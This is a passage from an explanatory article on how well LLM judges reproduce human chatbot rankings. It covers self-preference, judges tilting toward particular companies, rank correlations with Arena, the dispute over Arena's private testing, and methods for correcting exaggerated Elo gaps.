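Voters respond to presentation too. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), LMArena reported that adjusting its ranking for length and formatting changed the order of the chatbots. Formatting therefore causes disagreement only when judges and voters react to it differently. If both prefer a list to a paragraph, that shared preference makes them agree more often, even if the paragraph was the better answer.

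Style control is the same kind of correction as length control, with extra terms for headings, bold text and lists. If voters and a judge both like lists, correcting only the judge's ranking would make the two rankings look less similar. Correcting both would show whether the judge and voters agree on the rest of the answer, while correcting neither would show how well the judge predicts people's actual choices.

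### Factual accuracy

A voter may not notice a false statement, or may not have time to check it. Suppose chatbot B's letter about the dog cites a made-up local law against barking after 10 p.m. The user may vote for the letter because it sounds firm. A judge that detects the false citation may choose A's note instead. This would count as an error by the judge in the data.

LLM judges also miss errors. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Failures fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate run and was then given that solution as a reference.

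The JudgeBench results suggest that this weakness is now much smaller in the best judges. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. But the benchmark's questions have checkable answers, while many claims in ordinary chat concern obscure facts or recent events. Google's guidance also warns that LLM judges can miss incorrect or unsafe answers.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that adjusts its vote-based text and search rankings for factual accuracy (*Factuality in the Arena*). A judge that penalises false statements may agree better with the adjusted ranking than with the original. However, the adjusted ranking no longer measures only what voters preferred.

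A judge that disagrees with a human vote isn't necessarily wrong. Zheng and colleagues showed labelers GPT-4's reasoning when it disagreed with their choice. The labelers found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have changed their minds because GPT-4 had noticed something they missed, and others because a fluent explanation is persuasive. We can't separate these two effects without a test in which labelers see equally fluent arguments for the wrong answer.

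When a judge and a human voter disagree, which one is right also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The vote is correct by definition if the goal is to predict which chatbot people will choose, but it is only evidence of which answer serves people best, and it can be mistaken, particularly about facts.

### Self-preference

In September 2026, Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This increase is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the same model acting as a judge with average self-preference would choose them in 1.7 × 40% = 68%.

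The first evidence on whether LLM judges favour their own answers came from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who concluded that they had too little data to tell. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and the early Claude gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards text that resembles its own, even when that text is no better. Its answers may also really be better, since a strong model tends to write good answers, and if it is also a good judge it will prefer them. An experiment that only counts how often judges choose their own answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

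#### Comparing the judge with people

One way to separate a judge's bias from differences in answer quality is to have people rate the same answers. If a judge scores its own answers higher than other models' answers, and people also rate those answers higher, there is no sign of bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built a statistical model on this principle, using expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers and scores from nine LLM judges. The model also accounts for differences in how judges and people use rating scales, because a judge that scores every answer generously could otherwise seem to favour itself. Even after these adjustments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of models from the same family, higher than expected.

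*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test, which compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with "gold judgments" that stand in for the answers' true quality. The reliability of any such test depends on the ratings it uses as a standard. If people undervalue accurate answers and the judge doesn't, the judge may appear biased towards a model that is simply more accurate. Arena's comparison with voters has the same limitation.

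#### Questions with a correct answer

Questions with a correct answer avoid this problem. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two is right each time.

| | Questions | Judge chooses its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 70 | 68 |
| The rival's answer is right | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

The judge chose its own answers 83% of the time. A perfect evaluator would have chosen the judge's answers 70% of the time, so most of the self-preference is legitimate. The harmful part is the 15 questions on which the judge preferred its own wrong answer.

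Even those 15 errors may not show self-preference. They come from questions the model had already got wrong, so it may lack the knowledge to recognise the right answer. To check, an evaluator can give the judge the same questions with a wrong answer written by a third model. If the judge still chooses the wrong answer in about 15 of 30 cases, the errors come from a lack of knowledge. If it does so in only 5, the other 10 errors are probably due to self-preference.

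In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate from harmful self-preference. They found that much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate because these models were more often right. But when a capable model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced harmful self-preference.

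These results carry over only partly to chat, where there is often no correct answer. A model that rates detailed answers as more helpful will write detailed answers and reward them when judging, even if it doesn't recognise its own writing. This preference is harmless if users share it, but otherwise it makes the judge a poor guide to what users want, even though the judge favours detailed answers equally, whoever wrote them.

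#### Hiding who wrote the answer

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own text rose and fell with their ability to recognise it. This is evidence of bias, since the training changed the judge and not the quality of the answers.

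If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, disguising the answers should reduce this self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in the answers with synonyms, and self-preference fell. But it rose again when they removed more of the differences in style. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own answers by their meaning as well as their wording. However, once two answers have the same style, the judge has to choose by content, and it may prefer its own without recognising it, because it agrees with what the answer says or because the answer is better.

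#### Keeping self-preference out of a ranking

The simplest way to correct for a judge's bias toward its own answers is to ignore its verdicts on them. With several judges from different developers, each chatbot still gets verdicts from all the judges except itself. Judges may differ in severity, so an evaluator who uses scores has to make sure that leaving out a harsh or lenient judge doesn't shift the chatbot's average. Pairwise verdicts are less affected by this problem.

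Leaving out only the judge may not be enough. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour "student" models related to them, such as those from the same family. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference because the judge and the chatbot have different names. For example, a small company's chatbot trained on GPT's answers may do unusually well when GPT is the judge. To exclude such pairs, an evaluator needs to know which models produced each chatbot's training data, and developers often don't publish this.

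## Do judges put chatbots in the same order as people do?

LLM judges usually rank chatbots in roughly the same order as people do when the chatbots differ widely in strength. They are much less reliable for closely matched chatbots, and a different judge can produce a different order. A ranking averages many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, but errors that consistently favor one chatbot do not.

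### Random errors and tilts

Random errors shrink a lead without reversing it. If people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of battles and a judge reverses a random quarter of their verdicts, A still wins 55%. With 1,000 battles, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so A's lead is easy to detect. But the lead has halved, so establishing the order takes about four times as many battles with the judge as with people.

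Suppose the judge also favors B's style, which moves a further six percentage points from A to B. A's win rate falls to 49%, and B comes out ahead. More battles only make this wrong order look more certain, because after 10,000 battles 49% is two standard errors below 50%.

If people prefer A in a share p of battles, the judge reverses a share f of verdicts at random, and t is its tilt towards A, then

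judge's win rate for A = 50% + (1 − 2f) × (p − 50%) + t

If the judge has no bias towards either chatbot, it still puts them in the right order as long as f is below one half. A bias towards B reverses the order once it is larger than A's remaining lead.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or favour one chatbot. The judge with only random errors matches 75% of votes and ranks A above B, which is the right order. Another judge could match 89% of votes and still rank B first if all its errors favoured B, because A's win rate would fall from 60% to 49%.

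LLM judges can agree only weakly with people's votes on individual battles and still rank the chatbots in nearly the same order. Kargi and Salinas had eight open models each judge about 25,000 battles between 55 chatbots. Cohen's kappa with the human votes was only 0.15 to 0.23, but Spearman's rho with the human ranking was 0.87 to 0.98. Qwen3-32B had the second-lowest kappa, at 0.162, but a rho of 0.968.

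A judge can also get the order wrong without favouring any chatbot. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) analyses judges that behave the same way for every chatbot. This consistency is enough to recover the ranking if answers have only two levels of quality, such as right and wrong, but not if they have three or more. The ceiling effect described earlier is one way such a judge can get the order wrong.

### Where the correlations of 0.95 come from

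Much of the confidence in LLM judges rests on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, whose rankings have reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with Arena's. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what this correlation depends on by ranking 18 chatbots with both benchmarks' requests, 12 judges and several formats. The table shows the correlation with Arena for three of the judges, which either compared every pair of answers or scored each answer separately.

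| Judge and format | AlpacaEval requests | Arena-Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comparing | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o, average score | 0.854 | 0.963 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, comparing | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, average score | 0.560 | 0.686 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, comparing | 0.525 | 0.744 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, average score | 0.205 | 0.674 |

Arena-Hard's difficult requests gave higher correlations in all six rows, though not in every combination the team tried. The choice of judge made a larger difference. As judges comparing answers to Arena-Hard requests, GPT-3.5 reached a correlation of only 0.664 and Llama-2-7B only 0.284.

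The choice between scores and comparisons mattered mainly for weaker judges. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots about equally well with either, while Llama-3.1-70B ranked them well only with comparisons. Rankings usually got worse when judges were asked how much better the winner was. When GPT-4o had five possible verdicts instead of two, its correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.884 to 0.662.

Averaging the scores can also lose information. Smaller open judges gave most answers very similar scores, so the chatbots' averages hardly differed. Gao and colleagues instead compared two chatbots' scores on each request and counted the wins. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.560 to 0.884. But the method doesn't always help when scores are close together, since it lowered Mixtral's correlation on Arena-Hard from 0.674 to 0.269.

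The high correlations depend on including chatbots of very different strength. When the team counted only pairs of chatbots with similar Arena ratings, agreement fell sharply for almost every method. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, Kendall's tau dropped by about 0.25 for pairs within about 40 points of each other. In such pairs, people prefer the stronger chatbot in up to 56% of battles. The team left out pairs whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped, so uncertainty in the human ranking doesn't explain the drop.

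A judge's skill at picking the better of two answers did not reliably predict its skill at ranking chatbots. The order of the 12 judges changed considerably between the two measures. Tests with artificially misleading answers, such as LLMBar-Adversarial, predicted ranking skill less well than tests with ordinary answers. An evaluator who needs a ranking should therefore test the judge on ranking chatbots.

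### Tilts for and against particular chatbots

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) ran such a test on a larger scale. It compared 48 judge set-ups: ten LLMs, each used with four prompt formats, plus eight reward models. Every set-up graded 63 chatbots' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard requests, and the paper compared the resulting rankings with Arena's ranking for difficult English requests.

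The best set-up was Qwen2.5-72B choosing one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". Its tau was 0.83, which means it put about 8.5% of pairs in the wrong order. Arena had votes on 59 of the 63 chatbots, which make 1,711 pairs, so roughly 145 were in the wrong order. A tau of 0.83 isn't necessarily worse than a rho of 0.95, since tau is usually lower than rho for the same rankings. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o's comparisons on Arena-Hard had a rho of 0.944 and a tau of 0.804.

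Scoring each answer generally produced better rankings than comparing it with a fixed opponent, except with GPT-4o. The format affected the ranking almost as much as the choice of LLM did. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked chatbots as well as much larger LLMs did.

Gera and colleagues also looked for biases for or against particular chatbots by comparing each chatbot's win rates under a judge with its win rates in Arena votes. They first adjusted for many judges' tendency to exaggerate the difference between strong and weak chatbots. Most judges still favoured Athene-70B so much that they often ranked it first. They also underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking and had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Adding more judges would not remove a bias that most of them share.

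Judges with larger tilts tended to rank chatbots less accurately (a correlation of −0.56), while judges that exaggerated the differences between chatbots tended to rank them more accurately (0.55). Exaggeration distorts the size of the gaps but makes the order easier to detect.

The judges in this study graded answers to Arena-Hard requests, while the voters had judged answers to their own requests. Some of the disagreement between them may therefore come from the difference in requests.

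### A high correlation with the wrong leaders

A correlation over a long list says little about the few chatbots at the top, which are often the ones a reader wants to compare. Suppose people rank 20 chatbots, and a judge puts the top five in exactly the reverse order but gets the other 15 right. The squared differences in rank add up to 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40, so

rho = 1 − 6 × 40 / (20 × 399) = 0.97.

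Tau is 0.89, because only 10 of the 190 pairs are wrong. Most of the other pairs are easy, and they hide the errors.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, November 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-adjusted ranking of 23 chatbots. Arena-Hard publishes a raw score and a style-adjusted one, and their correlations with Arena's ranking were almost the same, at 0.905 and 0.882. The table shows both Arena-Hard scores for the five chatbots that Arena voters ranked highest.

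| Chatbot, in Arena's order | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 80.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.7 | 67.2 |

The raw score puts these five in the same order as the voters did. The adjusted score puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, and its rank correlation with Arena among the five is only about 0.2. Five chatbots are too few to show that the raw score is better at the top, and the raw score also wrongly ranks GPT-4o below the chatbots that came 9th and 10th of the 23 in Arena.

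All the alignment benchmarks in the comparison correlated less strongly with Arena than their developers reported at release. AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.761, or 0.746 with its correction for length. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the newer comparison included stronger chatbots, which are harder to tell apart.

Two tests that don't use a judge to grade chat answers correlated with Arena about as well as the benchmarks that do. IFEval, in which a program checks whether a chatbot followed formatting instructions, had a correlation of 0.919, slightly higher than any of the judge-based benchmarks. One version of AlignEval, which measures how well each chatbot judges answers rather than how well it writes them, reached 0.885. A high correlation with Arena is weak evidence that a judge shares voters' preferences, because strong chatbots tend to do well on many kinds of test.

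The leaders on Arena can be very close. In an undated snapshot of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* that includes a model from September 2025, the top five were within 11 points, from 1451 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1440 for a version of GPT-4o. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of battles. If a judge reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random, the leader would win 50.8%, and it would take about 16,000 battles for that lead to equal two standard errors. A bias of one percentage point toward the lower-ranked model would then reverse the order.

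### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

The most direct test is to compare judges' and people's verdicts on the same battles. Han and Kim published such a study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, in November 2026. They preregistered the hypothesis that judges would agree poorly with single votes (median kappa below 0.6) but still rank chatbots well (median tau above 0.8).

The researchers took 4,000 battles between nine chatbots, in 33 pairings, from a public set of Arena votes cast between April and July 2025. Each battle had a single request and a vote for one of the answers, because they excluded ties and "both are bad" votes. They gave five judges every battle with the answers in both orders, and the judges could choose A, B or a tie. If a judge's choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

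| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs in a different order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 |

The median kappa of 0.22 was consistent with the prediction, but the median tau of 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72) was below the predicted threshold. Leaving out Luna, the weakest judge, raises the median tau to 0.78, which is still below the threshold.

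The kappas are low partly because judges could declare ties and the selected voters could not. By a rough estimate from kappa and the share of ties, Flash-Lite matched the vote about 70% of the time when it chose a winner, Sonnet about 64% and Luna about 54%.

The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the two cheapest models in the top rows did. That doesn't mean their verdicts were worse, since they may have given more weight to accuracy and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this. Reasoning settings also differed. Luna ran with reasoning off, so its poor result may not hold with reasoning on.

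These results are less favourable than those in *JuStRank* or the study by Kargi and Salinas, even though the kappas are similar to those Kargi and Salinas found. One likely reason is that the nine chatbots were all among those with the most battles in mid-2025 and included no weak models such as LLaMA-13B.

Tau is also a coarse measure with only nine chatbots. Each pair in the wrong order lowers it by 0.056, so the threshold of 0.8 allows at most three errors. The human ranking is uncertain too, since the votes showed a statistically significant winner in only 23 of the 33 pairings. For every judge, the observed tau was within the range that random errors alone could produce, so the rankings alone can't show whether the judges had tilts.

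### What a second judge adds

An evaluator without human votes might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairings with a clear human winner, using the three low-cost judges. A judge or pair of judges reached a conclusion only if the lead was statistically significant, and a pair also had to agree on the winner.

| Judges | Pairings with a conclusion, of 23 | Conclusions that matched the human one |
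|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 90% of the conclusions two judges shared were right, compared with 80% for a single judge. The researchers had predicted a gain, but all of it came from filtering out Luna's errors. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy, because both were wrong about the same pairing. Adding Luna to either left 15 of the 23 pairings without a shared conclusion.

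Comparing two judges can therefore reveal that one is unreliable, but their agreement doesn't prove that both are right. An evaluator also needs some human votes to tell which judge to drop. Taking a majority vote of all five judges didn't help, because its tau was lower than the two best judges' tau.

### Pairings that more battles did not settle

Han and Kim next asked how many verdicts it takes for a judge to reliably pick the same winner as people. They drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles from each of the 23 pairings in which one chatbot led the human votes by at least ten percentage points. They counted a sample size as sufficient if the judge picked the same winner as people in at least 95% of the samples.

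With human votes, 25 battles were enough to settle 15 of the 23 pairings, and the other eight needed 50 or 100. With either Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 battles were enough for 22 pairings. Both models were therefore more consistent than individual voters, even though the comparison favoured the human votes, which also determined the correct winner. A judge that copied human votes and added random errors could not be more consistent than the voters.

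The other judges often failed to identify the right winner, even with the largest sample available, 100 battles. Sonnet failed on 6 pairings (26%), Opus on 8 (35%) and Luna on 16 (70%). In some of these pairings the judge preferred the wrong chatbot, and in others its preference was too close to 50% to show a winner. More battles might settle the close pairings, but they would only confirm the error in the others. Choosing a suitable judge therefore mattered more than collecting more verdicts from it.

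### Errors that several judges share

When two judges' errors are independent, both are unlikely to be wrong about the same battle. In the 2,351 battles where all three low-cost judges chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. The rate would have been only 3.5% if their errors were independent.

This could mean that the judges share a bias, but it would also happen when a voter is in the minority, because judges that correctly predict the majority would all disagree with that voter. We can't tell the two explanations apart with only one vote per battle.

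Much of the shared disagreement probably comes from individual voters, because it mostly disappeared when Han and Kim combined the votes for each pairing. All three judges were wrong about only one of the 23 pairings. Han and Kim also cite Arena's analysis of 1,460 battles from 2026, in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when all twelve judges chose the same answer.

### Which companies' chatbots the judges favoured

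The clearest evidence that judges favor some chatbots more than voters do comes from comparing their verdicts on each company's chatbots. The table shows the difference between the judge's average verdict and the voters', in percentage points of win rate. Companies appear in order of their best chatbot's place in the human ranking.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
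| Opus | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| Sonnet | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Haiku | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |
| Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |

Many of these differences are larger than the six-point tilt that reversed the order in the earlier example. Only some judges favoured their own company's chatbots. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite did, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, was harsher on Anthropic's chatbots than voters were, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's.

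Luna's preference for the three Anthropic chatbots probably explains much of its unusual ranking. Voters put those chatbots in the last three places, so a judge that favours them will put many pairs in the wrong order. Opus and Sonnet made a milder version of this error, both ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth when voters ranked it seventh.

The two judges with the best rankings also had large tilts. Haiku and Flash-Lite favoured Google most, followed by OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and Anthropic, the same order as in the table. Their tilts therefore widened the gaps in the human ranking without changing its order. They may just exaggerate differences between strong and weak chatbots, as many judges in *JuStRank* did. But if they consistently underrate Anthropic's style, they could rank a new set of chatbots badly when voters put an Anthropic model first. Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google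 is similarly ambiguous, because voters liked Google's chatbots too.

The study has other limits. Han and Kim had planned to use a sixth judge but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results. They used one prompt, in English, although at least 37% of the requests were in other languages. The results still show that an evaluator can't assume a new judge will rank chatbots well just because earlier judges did.

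### From second place to eighth

Arena-Hard is a public leaderboard that compares each chatbot with a fixed opponent. Kargi and Salinas report that switching from one judge to another lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and moved the chatbot from second place to eighth.

The margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points, far smaller than the 30-point difference, because they cover how much the result might vary with a different sample of requests but not with a different judge. The win rate might have fallen partly because one judge was harsher than the other on every challenger, but being equally harsh on all of them would not have changed Gemini's place.

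There are no human votes in this case, so we can't tell which position was closer to people's preferences. Publishing rankings from two or more judges would at least show readers which positions depend on the judge.

### Is Arena's ranking a sound yardstick?

Most of these studies treat Arena's ranking as the right answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles and 243 chatbots, and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that some of them had submitted models to it.

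"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized Chatbot Arena for letting companies test many versions of a chatbot privately and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in early 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. The highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other chatbots between them.

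Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is the reason that picking the best of several scores inflates the result. The software blogger Simon Willison similarly complained that Arena's first, shorter response skipped over the incentive to submit many models and publish only the best score.

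The size of the advantage is also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but their paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected this to shrink as new votes arrived.

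A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the versions differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical versions would, on average, be rated about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. This is small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak chatbot, but larger than the 11 points that separated the top five.

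If the versions really differ, a company that tests many of them will also find one that voters like more, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will adapt their chatbots to Arena's voters without making them better in general. A judge whose rankings don't reflect those voters' tastes would then appear to make more errors.

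The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on similar requests can greatly improve a chatbot's position in a judge's ranking. It doesn't show a similar gain with human voters because, as Arena pointed out, an LLM judge grades Arena-Hard.

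Arena disputed the claim of special treatment, saying any company could submit as many versions as its system could handle. It also promised some changes. If a company tests more than ten models in parallel before a release, Arena will mark the score as provisional until it has collected 2,000 new votes.

The dispute most affects studies that measure judges against the published leaderboard, especially when they compare its top models. Han and Kim compared judges with the votes on the same battles, so a lucky published score could not affect their results. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that Arena is not a true gold standard but used it because they had no better alternative.

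Human leaderboards can also differ in their top places. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranks models by the choices of Scale's users, and on September 20, 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. LMArena's snapshot had Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-5 Chat outside the top five. Both rankings could be right, because the two sites have different users and may have collected their votes at different times. A judge that disagrees with Arena about the leader may still agree with another group of people.

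## Do judges get the gaps between chatbots right, and can errors be corrected?

LLM judges often exaggerate the gaps between strong and weak chatbots, even when they get the ranking right. Evaluators can remove much of this error by giving narrow wins less weight than clear ones. The corrected ratings are still too imprecise to separate the leading chatbots, and the corrections depend on human votes.

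A ranking shows which chatbot is better but not by how much, and the size of the gap matters when the better chatbot costs more. If people prefer chatbot X to a cheaper chatbot Y in 52% of battles, most users would lose little by choosing Y. If they prefer X in 75%, X may be worth the higher price.

### The right order on a stretched scale

In the experiment described earlier, Kargi and Salinas also measured the gaps between chatbots. They calculated Elo ratings for the 55 chatbots from each of the eight judges' verdicts and compared them with ratings calculated the same way from human votes.

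The judges' rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by an average of 27.5 points for the best judge and 63.4 for the worst. Gemma 4 26B ranked the chatbots most accurately but had an average error of 55.9 points. Qwen3-32B ranked them almost as well, with half the error.

On average, the judges rated the weakest quarter of the chatbots 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. They therefore made the gap between a typical strong chatbot and a typical weak one about 100 points too wide. If two such chatbots were 300 points apart based on people's votes, the judges would put them about 400 apart, raising the stronger one's expected win rate from 85% to 91%.

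### Why a narrow win counts too much

Kargi and Salinas blame the step that turns scores into verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model receives one win as input whether the judge scored two answers 9 and 8, a small difference, or 8 and 2, a large one.

The discarded score differences contain useful information. The median difference was about 0.61 points when both chatbots came from the strongest quarter, and about 1.54 when one came from the strongest quarter and the other from the weakest. The judge's verdict was also more reliable when the difference was larger. In battles where both the voter and the judge chose a winner, they agreed 53% of the time when the difference was very small and 85% when it was more than 4 points.

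Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 65% of battles, which gives X a lead of 108 Elo points. Y still wins often because voters have different tastes. A judge applies much the same taste every time, and might score X two points higher than Y on the one-to-ten scale in 80% of battles and one point lower in the other 20%. If the evaluator counts only wins, X's lead grows to 241 Elo points.

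Judges that rarely declare ties probably widen the gaps too, because ties pull ratings together. Voters declared a tie in about 40% of battles, while judges did so in 13% to 47%, depending on the judge.

### Turning a score difference into a probability

The correction replaces each verdict with a probability. If s is answer A's score minus answer B's, then

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × s))

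The number β sets how much each point of difference counts. With a β of 0.5, the 9 against 8 now counts as 62% of a win, and the 8 against 2 as 95%. Two answers with equal scores get 50% each.

In the example of X and Y, X gets 73% of a win for each battle it leads by two points and 38% for each it loses by one. Its average is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 66%, which corresponds to a lead of about 115 points. This is much closer than 241 to the voters' 108. The Bradley-Terry model stays the same.

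Kargi and Salinas choose the β that makes the human votes most likely. For example, if voters side with the judge 62% of the time when its scores differ by one point, β would be about 0.5. They exclude tie votes from the fit. Counting each tie as half a win for each side roughly halved β and made the ratings about 7 points less accurate.

Each judge needs its own β because judges use the scale differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the largest score differences, 2.08 points on average, and had the smallest β. A two-point lead from DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as 67% of a win, while the same lead from Qwen3.5-27B counts as 77%.

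The researchers tested the method by treating each chatbot in turn as new and fitting β only on votes between the others. The table shows the average Elo error before and after the correction.

| Judge | β | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.54 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.38 | 48.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 47.4 | 14.4 |
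| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 34.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Average | | 45.9 | 17.9 |

The order of the chatbots hardly changed, and no rank correlation moved by more than 0.012. The correction therefore doesn't help a judge that ranks chatbots wrongly. An average error of 17.9 points is also larger than the 11 points that separated the top five chatbots in the Arena snapshot described earlier.

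The evaluator needs human votes on some older chatbots but none on the new one. In a smaller test with three judges, the average error was 19.2 points when the researchers fitted β on votes between only five chatbots, and 17.8 when they used 44.

The correction also makes the choice of scale less important. Three of the judges rescored about 5,000 battles on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100, and with a single overall score from 0 to 10. Changing the format moved a judge's average error by 14 to 28 points without the correction, but by 1 to 3 points with a separate β for each format. On the 0-to-100 scale, β was about a tenth of its value on the one-to-ten scale, as the difference in units would suggest. This test is a little less strict than the main one, because the votes used to fit β included votes on the chatbots being rated.

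### Does the size of the difference matter?

Kargi and Salinas also tested a simpler correction, which counted every win as 75% of a win, whatever the score difference. It worked about as well as their own method, with an average error of 17.5 points compared with 17.8 in the same test. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making all verdicts less decisive rather than from distinguishing narrow wins from clear ones. This weakens their explanation that the main problem is the lost information about score differences.

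The comparison makes the crude method look better than it is, because the researchers tried several percentages and kept the best, 75%. The error was 27.0 points with 65% and 19.5 with 85%. An evaluator would need human votes to choose the percentage, just as for β.

A ranking based on the most common verdict of all eight judges had an average error of 56 points, compared with 47.6 for a typical single judge. It put the chatbots in a slightly better order, but the vote turned many weak preferences into full wins. Averaging the judges' corrected probabilities instead reduced the error to 15.9 points, compared with 18.5 for a typical single judge with the correction.

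The correction goes slightly too far. After it, the weakest quarter of the chatbots came out 12 points too high and the strongest quarter 24 points too low, so the gap between the two groups was about 36 points too small. Before the correction, the gap was 100 points too large.

The correction can also fail if a judge's score differences barely predict which answer voters prefer. On votes from ComparIA, a French government site similar to Arena, the two Qwen judges agreed with voters hardly more often when they scored two answers far apart than when they scored them close together. Their β fell to about 0.13, which put every probability near 50% and moved the ratings closer together. The average error still fell, from 82.9 to 47.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but the rank correlation dropped from 0.845 to 0.660. A lower average error therefore doesn't show that a correction has worked, because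 moving every chatbot's rating towards the middle can also reduce it.

### How far off could a new chatbot's rating be?

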